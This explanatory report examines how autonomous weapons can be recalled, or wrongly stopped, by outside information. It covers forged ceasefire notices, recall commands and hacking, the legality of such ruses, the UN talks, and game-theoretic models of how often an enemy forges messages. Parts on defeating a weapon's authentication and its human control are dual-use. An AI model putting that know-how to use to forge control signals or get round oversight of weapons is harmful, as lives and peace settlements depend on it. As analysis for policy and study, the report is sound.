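# Robustness of autonomous weapons to manipulated or ambiguous outside information

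## What it means for a weapon to call off an attack on outside information

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries already use some, chiefly against incoming missiles and other military hardware. After a person activates such a weapon but before it strikes, the reason for the attack can disappear because a commander changes the order, the enemy surrenders, or two governments agree to a ceasefire. The weapon can then stop only if it receives outside information, which means anything that reaches it after launch other than its own stored instructions, from satellite navigation to news. Anyone who gains from the attack going ahead or stopping has a motive to forge, block or delay that information.

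### The submersibles and the cruiser

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes a scenario in which the United States and China are at war in the South China Sea. The United States sends a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles to patrol there and sink any Chinese navy ship they meet. Each side then destroys many of the other's communication satellites and much of its command network in the Pacific. Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire so that the two governments can negotiate an armistice. During the talks, a submersible that has not received word of the ceasefire sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Straits of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the submersibles until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

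Leys offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a sinking is. It does show how such a weapon could undermine a peace settlement. Leys draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that coercive bargaining needs credible assurances as well as credible threats, because an opponent will settle only if it believes that settling will end the violence. Some Japanese soldiers went on fighting on remote islands long after 1945, but they could do so little harm that Japan's promise of peace still held. A submersible that can sink a cruiser makes the same promise worthless. Leys's submersibles became non-recallable, meaning that their own side could not stop them after release, because satellites were lost. The engineer Jeremy Straub has considered building non-recallable weapons on purpose, as a deterrent.

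To abort is to call off an attack after the weapon has been released. The sinking of the cruiser is a missed abort, because the weapon attacked when it should have stopped. The submersible carried out its orders exactly, without malfunctioning, but those orders did not fit the circumstances that day.

The opposite error is a false abort, where the weapon stops an attack that should have gone ahead. If China had sent the submersibles a convincing but false ceasefire notice in the first week of the war, it would have removed them from the fighting without finding any of them. Making a weapon more likely to accept a stop message lowers the risk that it attacks when it should have stopped, but raises the risk of a false abort, unless the change also makes true messages easier to tell from false ones.

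A weapon's default rule determines whether it stops or continues when it receives no outside information. Leys's submersibles continued. If their designers had made them stand down after some days without contact, the cruiser would have survived, but the attack on the satellites would also have disarmed the submersibles while the war was still on.

How much harm each error does depends on the weapon. The Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against cruise missiles, can find and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a missile may hit the ship in the time a sailor needs to approve the shot. A false abort can therefore leave the ship to be destroyed. For a submersible that has been waiting two weeks for a target, another hour's delay does much less harm, but a missed abort can restart a war.

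### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Phalanx and the submersible both fall under the usual broad definition of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats the US Department of Defense's 2023 wording as typical. It covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons whose operator can still step in therefore count, as do decades-old machines such as missile interceptors and landmines. The landmine is the simplest case, because its sensor registers a weight or a touch and it has no way to receive word that the war is over.

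Diplomats have been working towards a narrower definition. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The definition the group agreed in 2026 adds that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this still covers too much, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. They also raise an objection more relevant to aborting: most definitions depend on what a weapon *can* do and so, read strictly, exclude a weapon that has broken down. Lundgren and Wood therefore add "if properly functioning" to their own definition, so that rules written for working weapons also cover damaged ones.

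No such rule exists yet. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in an automatic UN transcript, and The Express Tribune (2026) counted 128 countries behind the agreed text. In November, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states hold these talks, gave experts two years to develop an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that states have not agreed on which uses to prohibit or what shared measures would secure compliance with the laws of war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and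 International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a treaty to require human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation.

Much of the debate classifies human supervision by the person's place in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch drew the distinction that Leys and many others use. A human is in the loop when people select and engage the targets, and on the loop when the machine does so but a supervisor can override it. The human is out of the loop when the machine selects and engages targets and no one can override it. Only the last two are autonomous weapons in the sense used here, and the 2012 US directive covered both.

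Leys reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objects to treating these labels as fixed properties of a machine. In the Board's view, people and computers divide the tasks between them, and the division can shift during a single mission. The submersibles support this view, because American officials expected to regain control of them once the satellites were back. The same machines were therefore on the loop while the link worked and out of the loop while it was down. China moved them from one category to the other by attacking satellites, and jamming can do the same to drones in current wars. A label assigned at the factory is thus a poor guide to whether anyone can stop the weapon when it is used.

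### Four kinds of outside information

What could have stopped the submersible? Leys does not sort the possibilities, but they fall into four kinds according to where the information starts.

| Kind | Who can produce it | Who can fake it | How fast it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands, such as a recall command | The weapon's own side | Someone who has stolen its secret keys or broken into its software | Within seconds over a working radio link; not at all without one |
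| Signals from people on the scene, such as a white flag or a protective emblem | Anyone near the target | The same people, at almost no cost | At once, but only within range of the weapon's sensors |
| Physical measurements: position, radio emissions, ground tremors | Nature, or equipment such as navigation satellites and radars | Someone with suitable equipment; very hard for a large tremor | Radio almost at once; tremors in roughly two minutes over 1,000 km |
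| Public information: news, diplomatic statements | Governments, international bodies, the press, anyone who can publish | Almost anyone | Minutes to days after the event |

A recall command, an order to abort from the weapon's own side, fits the case best and is what the American officials wanted to send. Authentication checks that a message comes from its claimed sender and that nobody has altered it. This protects a recall command against forgery, but it does not help the command reach the weapon, and it helps little if the enemy has already broken into the weapon's software. Leys cites the philosopher Michal Klincewicz, who argues that any weapon able to tell targets apart in the confusion of battle must run software so complex that it will contain weaknesses hackers can exploit.

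The cruiser's crew could have signalled too, but they had the same strong reason to announce a ceasefire whether or not there was one. Such signals are both valuable and suspect because they come from the people with the most at stake. They are also hard for a machine to recognise. Leys considers it difficult to tell a tank from a minivan, and harder still to tell an armed enemy from a journalist with a camera or from an enemy trying to surrender. The ICRC adds that a person's protected status can change rapidly before a strike, so a correct reading may not stay correct for long.

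A weapon can take physical measurements without anyone's cooperation. In Leys's scenario, taken literally, a position check would have been enough to save the cruiser, because the order was to patrol the South China Sea and the Straits of Malacca lie beyond its edge. The same check would not have protected a cruiser a day's sailing to the east, and a submersible deep under water receives no satellite navigation, so it has to estimate its position. A more basic limit is that instruments cannot detect a ceasefire directly, because it is an agreement and has no physical signature of its own. They can register a position, a distant explosion or a radar that has gone quiet, but a quiet radar may mean either peace or a crew that is hiding.

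News reports would have stated directly that there was a ceasefire, and they would have gone out by many routes. An enemy can destroy a military satellite network more easily than it can silence every broadcaster in the world. But the weapon would need software that reads ordinary language, such as a language model (an AI system trained on text to read and write it), and ordinary language is often ambiguous. "The parties have agreed a ceasefire" does not specify when the ceasefire begins or which waters it covers, so even an honest report can lead to either error. The openness that makes news hard to block also makes it among the easiest messages to forge, while the message the submersible had most reason to trust was the easiest to cut off.

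### Misled, late or unpredictable

Three different troubles can lie behind a wrong attack or a wrong stop, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

A weapon is misled when it acts correctly on false information, such as a forged ceasefire notice, or on true information that it has misread. The remedy is better checks on messages and sources.

The cruiser, by contrast, sank because true information had not arrived. Better checks would have changed nothing, because there was no message to check. The remedies for this problem are sturdier links, shorter missions or a different default rule, and they can work directly against the remedies for deception. Leys notes that commanders may protect a weapon from hackers by cutting its wireless links, much as a ship goes radio silent, but that they then give up command over it. The weapon can no longer receive any recall command, whether forged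 or real.

Autonomous weapons can be unpredictable even when their information is good and on time. In Leys's scenario, this unpredictability starts a war when an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air defence system as hostile and fires first. Both machines are destroyed, so neither side can recover the logs that might explain the clash. As evidence that software can surprise its owners, Leys cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, whose games against itself seemed alien to expert players. He also cites trading programs that observers have accused of causing sudden market crashes by reacting to one another faster than people could follow.

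These analogies come from a game and a market, not from weapons. His argument from incentives is stronger. A more adaptable enemy can exploit a perfectly predictable weapon, so militaries have a reason to tolerate some unpredictability, and lessons from two old systems may not hold for their successors. The Defense Science Board has suggested recorders that would explain a weapon's actions afterwards, which would help an inquiry but not an officer who needs to know beforehand whether the weapon will obey a recall command.

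### What weapons in service respond to

Public accounts describe no weapon in service that aborts an attack because of news or diplomatic statements. The ICRC lists the sensor inputs that trigger force in existing autonomous weapons as heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. It also says that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene, and that operators of the defensive systems in use can cancel or suspend an attack.

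In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that most weapons able to acquire and engage targets on their own were defensive and under human supervision. The only offensive type they knew of was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until a target appears. People set its flying time, area and target category in advance. The weapon can enforce the first two limits with a clock and a position estimate, without relying on anyone's announcement.

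This evidence is indirect. The ICRC was listing what triggers a weapon, not everything that might hold it back, and the survey is nine years old. Leys also points out that much of the advanced work on these weapons is secret, so a weapon that uses news reports could exist without appearing in either source. Still, the two sources support the conclusion that today's ordinary autonomous weapon relies on sensors, preset limits and a supervising human.

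There is no public record of false or missed aborts by such a weapon, so the evidence has to come from systems that resemble it in some respect. Commanders in past wars acted on false or late reports with lives at stake, but they were people, who could doubt a message for reasons no one had written down. Language models in experiments read conflicting reports much as the weapon's software might, but no one is harmed when they misjudge one. Drones and ships that lose their links or receive false positions face a real adversary, but the missing or false information concerns where they are rather than whether the war has ended.

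## When the law requires an attack to stop, and which signals may not be faked

The laws of war give three grounds for stopping an attack already under way. The target may turn out to be protected, the people under attack may surrender, or the two sides may agree to suspend the fighting. An enemy can lie about any of these, and some of those lies are war crimes while others are ordinary tactics.

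### The duty to cancel, and what a ceasefire changes

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the general duty to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection. Attackers must do the same if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists much the same duty as binding on all states.

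The article does not specify to whom the change must become apparent. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. Under that interpretation, an officer who has lost contact with a submersible does not break this duty by failing to recall it. The legal question is then whether the launch was lawful, because Article 57 also requires planners to take feasible precautions, and an officer who releases a weapon that nobody can stop has given up one of them. The officer also cannot pass the duty to the weapon. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS recorded that the laws of war bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. If the weapon's camera registers a school bus, the legal question is whether people arranged for that detection to stop the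 attack.

A warship remains a military target during a ceasefire, so Article 57 would not have protected the cruiser in Leys's scenario. The relevant rules are in the 1907 Hague Regulations. Under Article 36, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement, although the war legally continues. Article 38 requires official and timely notice of the armistice to the authorities and the troops, and hostilities stop on that notice or on a date the parties have fixed. The Regulations do not separately define a ceasefire, so its effect depends on what the parties agreed.

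A soldier's duty to stop begins with official notice or the agreed date, so a weapon that waits for a recall command from its own side follows the Regulations more closely than one that stands down after a news broadcast. But if the armistice fixes a date, an attack after that date violates it even if the notice never reached the weapon. If the violation is serious, Article 40 allows the other side to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once.

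Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who clearly express an intention to surrender, are in the enemy's power, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule applies to anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. An army therefore cannot easily excuse an attack on such a person by saying that its weapon's camera was too poor to recognise them.

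### Perfidy and lawful ruses

Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the laws of war protect him, or oblige him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. The article's examples include faking a surrender, wounds or civilian status. The article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, which mislead the enemy without abusing that kind of trust.

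Forging a recall command is probably lawful. The US Army's 1956 field manual on land warfare listed using the enemy's signals and passwords as a legitimate ruse, along with issuing bogus orders that seem to come from the enemy's commander. The law therefore does little to protect recall commands, the most direct way to stop a weapon, so the weapon's owners have to rely on authentication. The faked surrender video of 2022, in which Ukraine's president seemed to tell his troops to lay down their arms, also resembles a bogus order more than a feigned surrender.

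Much of the false news that a news-reading weapon would encounter is lawful too. An army may spread a false report of a defeat, a coup or a general's death. The important exception is a false report that the fighting has ended. The Hague Regulations prohibit improper use of the flag of truce and permit ruses, but they contain no specific rule on false claims of an armistice. The 1956 manual had such a rule, under which it was treacherous to broadcast to the enemy that the two sides had agreed an armistice when they had not. The current US Law of War Manual, issued by the Department of Defense in 2015, keeps that view, based on the good faith that enemies owe each other in non-hostile dealings.

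A manual sets out one government's view of the law, and Article 37 fits this case less well. It applies only when the deception leads to death, injury or capture. If China had used a false armistice to make the submersibles stand down and had then left them alone, nobody would have been hurt. Lawyers could also dispute whether deceiving software betrays "the confidence of an adversary", although the officers who rely on that software do have confidence that can be betrayed.

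| False message | Probable legal treatment |
|---|---|
| Forged recall command | Lawful ruse |
| False report of a defeat or a coup | Lawful ruse |
| False announcement of an armistice | Treacherous in the US view; unsettled under Article 37 |
| Feigned surrender used to kill an enemy | Perfidy |
| Feigned surrender that only makes a drone turn away | Probably outside Article 37, but misuse of a white flag is unlawful in itself |
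| Red cross painted on an ammunition truck | Unlawful even if nobody is harmed |

These rules bind the parties to a conflict and those who act for them. They do not cover a hoaxer with no link to either side, a newspaper that makes an honest mistake, or a diplomat whose optimistic remark about the talks is true but vague. Any of them could cause a weapon that reads the news to abort an attack by mistake, without breaking the laws of war.

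### Whether a machine can recognise surrender

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), argues that machines are unlikely to recognise surrender reliably in the near future. Soldiers communicate surrender in whatever way their situation allows. Raised hands may be a surrender, a greeting or the start of an ambush, and telling them apart requires working out what the person intends. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, likewise said in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that, based on the technology now visible, machines do not understand contextual signals as people do.

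Sparrow objects to weapons that cannot recognise surrender and that operate for a long time before they strike. He thinks this inability need not rule out a weapon that leaves the enemy little time to surrender between launch and impact. This distinction explains why the objection need not extend to artillery shells, which cannot accept a surrender either. A shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, while a loitering weapon may circle for hours above people who have ample opportunity to surrender.

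A second reply is to avoid using such weapons against people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on soldiers who are surrendering. The proposal would avoid this problem for missiles, which have no crew. But tanks and warships have crews, and a ship's crew can surrender by hauling down its flag, so a weapon that targets ships would still need a way to detect surrender.

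In defense of autonomous weapons, the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot does not need to protect itself and can therefore hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. That makes waiting less risky, but the robot still has to interpret what it sees. Armies could also agree on a surrender signal that a machine can read, such as a radio beacon. But Article 41 would still protect a soldier who has no beacon and raises his hands, and soldiers could fake surrender by switching on a beacon whenever a drone came near.

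Steven Umbrello and Nathan Gabriel Wood (2021) argue that soldiers who face far superior machines may already be "in the power" of the enemy, which would legally protect them before they give any signal. On that view, a very capable weapon would have to judge how helpless its target is as well as whether the target has surrendered.

In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, surrendered to a US Navy Pioneer drone that had flown over their positions. People on the drone's ship were watching its video. This is good evidence that a camera can convey a surrender to a person, but it doesn't show whether software could have recognised one.

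### A protective emblem that computers can check

The ICRC has been working since 2020 on a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart of the red cross for the computers of hospitals and relief organisations. The emblem would let a hacker in a military unit recognise that a server belongs to a hospital, which the hacker may otherwise have no way of knowing.

Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich published a design in 2023 in which a hospital's system sends out a digitally signed statement that it is protected. Governments or other authorities sign endorsements of the hospital's key. The attacker's software checks these signatures against the authorities it trusts, so a stranger cannot simply copy the emblem onto another machine. The software can do this without revealing that an attack is coming, since attackers would otherwise have a good reason never to check.

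Some protective signals for machines already exist. An annex to Additional Protocol I provides for medical aircraft to identify themselves by a flashing blue light, radio messages and radar transponders, but anyone with the equipment can imitate these signals. The digital emblem would add authentication. A valid signature proves who vouched for a system, but that party may be lying. A government could falsely endorse a command post as a hospital, although the signature would help investigators trace the abuse.

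In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together states and the Red Cross movement, encouraged the ICRC to continue the work. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025. States would still have to give the emblem legal standing by adopting a new protocol or amending the annex.

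The method would work poorly for surrender, because a soldier may decide to surrender within seconds and nobody can certify that decision in advance. A hospital keeps its protected status for years, which gives an authority time to vouch for it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS says states should ensure that operators can deactivate a weapon in time, "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" is a large concession, because it allows a weapon that can't be recalled as long as it has a timer. Leys's submersibles could have carried a one-month timer, satisfied the clause and still sunk the cruiser after two weeks. States accepted a much tighter limit in a 1907 Hague convention, which required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control.

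The draft also provided for limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements. Another clause was meant to prevent the weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention. A weapon that aborts an attack because of a news report arguably makes such a modification, and the clause did not distinguish changes that stop an attack from changes that widen it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from September 2026, Türkiye understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander could avoid the problem by authorising the weapon before launch to abort on certain kinds of news.

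The ICRC praised the July 2026 draft for requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September the chair tried to keep them by adding explanations. The final report still omitted all four terms, along with references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

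The final report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair added that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. That is a weaker safeguard than reliability, because an officer can understand how a weapon should respond to a recall command even if no one has measured how often it does. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's list of cuts mentions the deactivation clause.

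Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye told the group that human control sets no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia said the forms of control are up to each state, and Austria complained of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations.

The review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Pressure for a treaty had been growing. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October, and that Peru's ambassador had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. WGCU reported that the United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

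Under the conference's two-year mandate, the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's president said, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss radio and television. About 100 countries had supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

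The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a protocol in 2028 as well. Countries frustrated by the same procedure over landmines negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process. WGCU notes that the United States never ratified that treaty but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles.

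## What a signal can prove when an enemy can fake or delay it

The laws of war let an enemy forge recall commands and spread most kinds of false news, so a weapon's designers cannot trust every message it receives. They have to decide how likely a ceasefire must be before the weapon stops, and estimate how much a report of one raises that likelihood. Both calculations need only elementary probability once someone supplies the numbers. But one of the numbers depends on what the enemy does, so the designers also need game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

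### The threshold for stopping

Take a weapon that has found a target, and let p be the probability that a ceasefire is in force. C1 is the cost of a false abort and C2 the cost of a missed abort. Stopping is a mistake only if there is no ceasefire, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Attacking is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C2. Stopping is the cheaper choice when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

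p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The right-hand side is the abort threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, and the weapon should stop when a ceasefire is more likely than not. If a missed abort is four times as bad as a false one, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, and the weapon should stop once the probability of a ceasefire exceeds 20%, even though the war is probably still going on. For a Phalanx gun protecting a ship, a false abort is the worse error. If it is nine times as bad as firing during a ceasefire, the threshold is 0.90.

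This rule comes from comparing expected losses, not from any study of weapons. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, applies the same method to a government that faces a military threat and does not know whether the challenger would fight. With the payoffs he assumes, the government should resist as long as the probability that the challenger would fight is below 0.80.

The threshold also helps determine what the weapon should do by default when no message can get through. The weapon then has only its prior, the probability it started with, and should continue if that is below the threshold and stop if it is above. A default that suits the first week of a war may therefore be wrong when negotiators are meeting.

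### What one announcement proves

An invented example shows how much an announcement's value as evidence depends on how often it is faked. A weapon like Leys's submersible has a target within reach at 1,000 moments. A ceasefire is in force at 100 of them, so the prior probability of a ceasefire is 0.10. A true announcement reaches the weapon with probability 0.95, so it receives 95 of them. At each of the other 900 moments, a fake announcement appears with probability f. A missed abort is four times as bad as a false one, so the weapon should abort when the probability of a ceasefire is above 0.20.

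If f is 0.01, there are 9 fakes. Of the 104 announcements, 95 are true, so an announcement raises the probability of a ceasefire to about 0.91 and the weapon stops. If f is 0.5, there are 450 fakes. Now only 95 of 545 announcements are true, the probability is about 0.17, and the weapon goes on attacking even when the announcement is genuine. This calculation is Bayes' rule, and the updated probability is the posterior:

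posterior = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × f)

| Chance of a fake (f) | Posterior after an announcement | Better response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | Stop | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 | Stop | 0.11 |
| 0.42 | 0.20 | Either | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | Attack | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | Attack | 0.40 |

The expected loss counts a false abort as 1 and a missed abort as 4, averaged over all 1,000 moments. A weapon with no radio would attack every time and miss all 100 ceasefires, for an expected loss of 0.40. Announcements cut that loss to 0.03 when fakes are rare, but no longer reduce it once f reaches about 0.42.

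If fakes are frequent, the owner can let the weapon keep trusting reports or make it ignore them. If it trusts them, the enemy can switch it off half the time it should be fighting. If it ignores them, it will attack through every real ceasefire. Ignoring reports has a slightly lower expected loss in this example (0.40 against 0.47), but some of those losses are attacks that could restart a war.

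### A second source, or a copy of the first

Corroboration can restore some of the evidential value a signal loses when an enemy can fake it. If f stays at 0.5 and a second source is just as unreliable as the first but independent of it, the second source confirms about 90 of the 95 true announcements and 225 of the 450 fakes. When both sources report a ceasefire, the posterior is 90 out of 315, or about 0.29. That is above the threshold, so the weapon stops, which it would not do on either report alone.

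A second source that only copies the first adds no evidence. If a website reprints whatever the first source publishes, it repeats all 95 true announcements and all 450 fakes, so the posterior stays at 0.17. If ten outlets carry the same agency story and the weapon's software counts each as an independent source, it will compute a posterior of about 0.99 when the right figure is still 0.17.

Most real sources lie somewhere between these cases. An enemy who has forged one report will probably try to forge the next, so the value of a second report depends on the chance that the second forgery succeeds once the first has. In the example, two matching reports justify stopping as long as that chance is below about 0.80. Separate equipment doesn't guarantee independence, because two ministries of the same enemy government may use different transmitters and still share the same goal.

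Requiring two reports also makes the weapon miss more true ceasefires, about 10 of the 100 instead of 5, because both announcements now have to arrive. Anyone who can block one of the sources can make it miss them all. Without blocking, requiring two reports is still better at f = 0.5, because the expected loss falls from 0.40 to about 0.26.

These figures assume that the first source behaves as it did before the second one appeared, but a human source may not. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which extra senders, or better outside information, lead senders to reveal less, which can leave the receiver worse off.

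### What waiting costs

Confirmation takes time, and the weapon may attack in the meantime. Suppose a weapon checks for messages every 24 hours and attacks at an average rate of 0.02 an hour, or about once every two days. If a ceasefire is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, an average of 12 hours will pass before the weapon can receive the news. It will make an average of 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 attacks in that time, even if a true report arrives at the first check and the weapon accepts it immediately.

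If the weapon waits another 12 hours for a second source, the average delay becomes 24 hours and the expected number of attacks doubles to 0.48. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one attack during the ceasefire rises from about 21% to about 38%, and a single attack was enough to end the talks in Leys's scenario.

Checking every hour would cut the first delay to 30 minutes and the expected number of attacks to 0.01, but a submersible that keeps coming up to listen is easier to find. The weapon could also prevent the extra attacks by holding its fire while it waits for confirmation, but an enemy who forges one report a day could then keep it idle for half of every day without producing the second report.

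Someone who wants the war to continue, such as a faction that opposes the peace, can keep the weapon attacking by blocking its daily checks, without forging anything. Each blocked check adds 24 hours of delay and another 0.48 expected attacks. Delay can also stop a weapon that should be fighting, if a genuine ceasefire notice arrives after the ceasefire has collapsed.

### Why the enemy sets the rate of fakes

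An enemy can raise f deliberately, so a low rate of fakes in peacetime is poor evidence about wartime. This makes f different from the false-alarm rate of a smoke detector, which engineers can measure in a laboratory and expect to find again in a kitchen. If designers measure f = 0.01 and program the weapon to trust announcements on that basis, they give the enemy a reason to raise f.

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and nothing ties its content to the truth. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a graduate lecture at MIT, includes the standard result that cheap talk conveys nothing if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action. The crew of Leys's cruiser wants the same action whether or not there is a ceasefire. If one message worked better than the others, the crew would send it in both cases, so it would not distinguish them. In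 the example, f rises to 1, and an announcement leaves the probability of a ceasefire at about 0.10, where it began.

In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that babbling is always possible in a cheap-talk game, even between parties whose interests are identical. The sender has no reason to choose messages carefully if the receiver ignores them all, and the receiver has no reason to heed messages chosen carelessly. Even two governments that both want a weapon to stop therefore need to agree beforehand on a stop message.

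Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. In the best available equilibrium, the receiver learns more as the two sides' preferences grow closer.

An honest mediator between the two sides may have good reason to stay vague about the progress of talks, and a weapon that reads the news would have to work with those vague statements. Suppose the weapon's owner must choose how long to suspend operations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mediator knows what length would suit the owner, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, but always wants the pause to be 0.1 longer than that. By the formula in Wolitzky's lecture, the mediator can credibly send at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the owner responds with the midpoint of the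 range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right length for the owner is exactly 0.3, the mediator would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so exaggerating gains nothing. Finer messages would tempt the mediator to overstate. If the mediator wanted 0.25 more instead of 0.1, no message would be informative.

An enemy's costless statements can still be informative in some cases. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) finds that they can change beliefs when the threatened state has options besides backing down or standing firm, such as arming or seeking allies. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010), which presents a companion model, finds that costless signals can be highly informative when two issues are at stake, but not when there is only one.

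An autonomous weapon might have to choose between two ships, for example. An enemy that would be equally sorry to lose either ship could credibly say which one carries prisoners. Wolitzky doubts that equilibria based on such indifference are robust, because a sender with a small private preference could act on it instead of telling the truth. An enemy navy is likely to have such a preference, since it will seldom value two ships equally. A ceasefire notice is even harder to make credible, because the enemy wants the weapon to hold fire whether or not there is a ceasefire.

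### Messages that a liar cannot afford

A message can carry information despite opposed interests if sending it harms a liar more than an honest sender. For example, pulling a fleet back to port during a ceasefire uses fuel and reduces readiness somewhat, but doing so in the middle of a war gives the other side control of the sea.

The extra loss from bluffing has to be large to prevent it. In Slantchev's model, winning without a fight is worth 10 to a challenger. If making a threat lowers a weak challenger's payoff by 11, he never bluffs, even if he is certain that the bluff would work, so the defender can believe every threat. If it lowers his payoff by 7, he bluffs exactly as often as when the threat had no direct effect on his payoff, but the defender resists with probability 3/20 instead of 1/2.

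Suppose the enemy loses a quarter as much by forging an announcement as it gains if the weapon stops. The enemy would always forge if the weapon stopped at every announcement and never forge if it stopped at none, so the only stable outcome lies in between. The enemy forges with probability 0.42, which puts the posterior on the threshold, and the weapon stops at one announcement in four, which makes the enemy's average gain from forging zero. Doubling the enemy's loss from forging makes the weapon stop at half of the announcements, but the enemy forges as often as before and the owner's expected loss stays at 0.40. The owner's loss falls only when the enemy would lose more by forging than it gains from a stop, because the enemy then gives up forging. By this reasoning, a security measure that makes forgery only somewhat harder may not help the owner at all.

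Wolitzky notes that cheap-talk models assume a receiver who cannot commit to a rule in advance, and that commitment makes more outcomes possible. A weapon's software can provide that commitment. If the owner programs the weapon to stop for slightly fewer than one announcement in four, and the enemy knows this, the enemy no longer gains by forging announcements. Every announcement is then true, and the expected loss drops from 0.40 to about 0.31. But the weapon would deliberately ignore roughly three true announcements in four, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to stop on official notice. For the rule to deter forgery, the enemy would also have to believe what the owner says about the software.

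*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two main ways governments can make their messages costly. A government can sink costs by taking steps that are expensive from the start, such as moving the fleet, or tie its hands by creating a penalty that its leaders suffer later if they break their word. A president who announces a ceasefire on national television ties her hands, since voters may punish her for breaking it.

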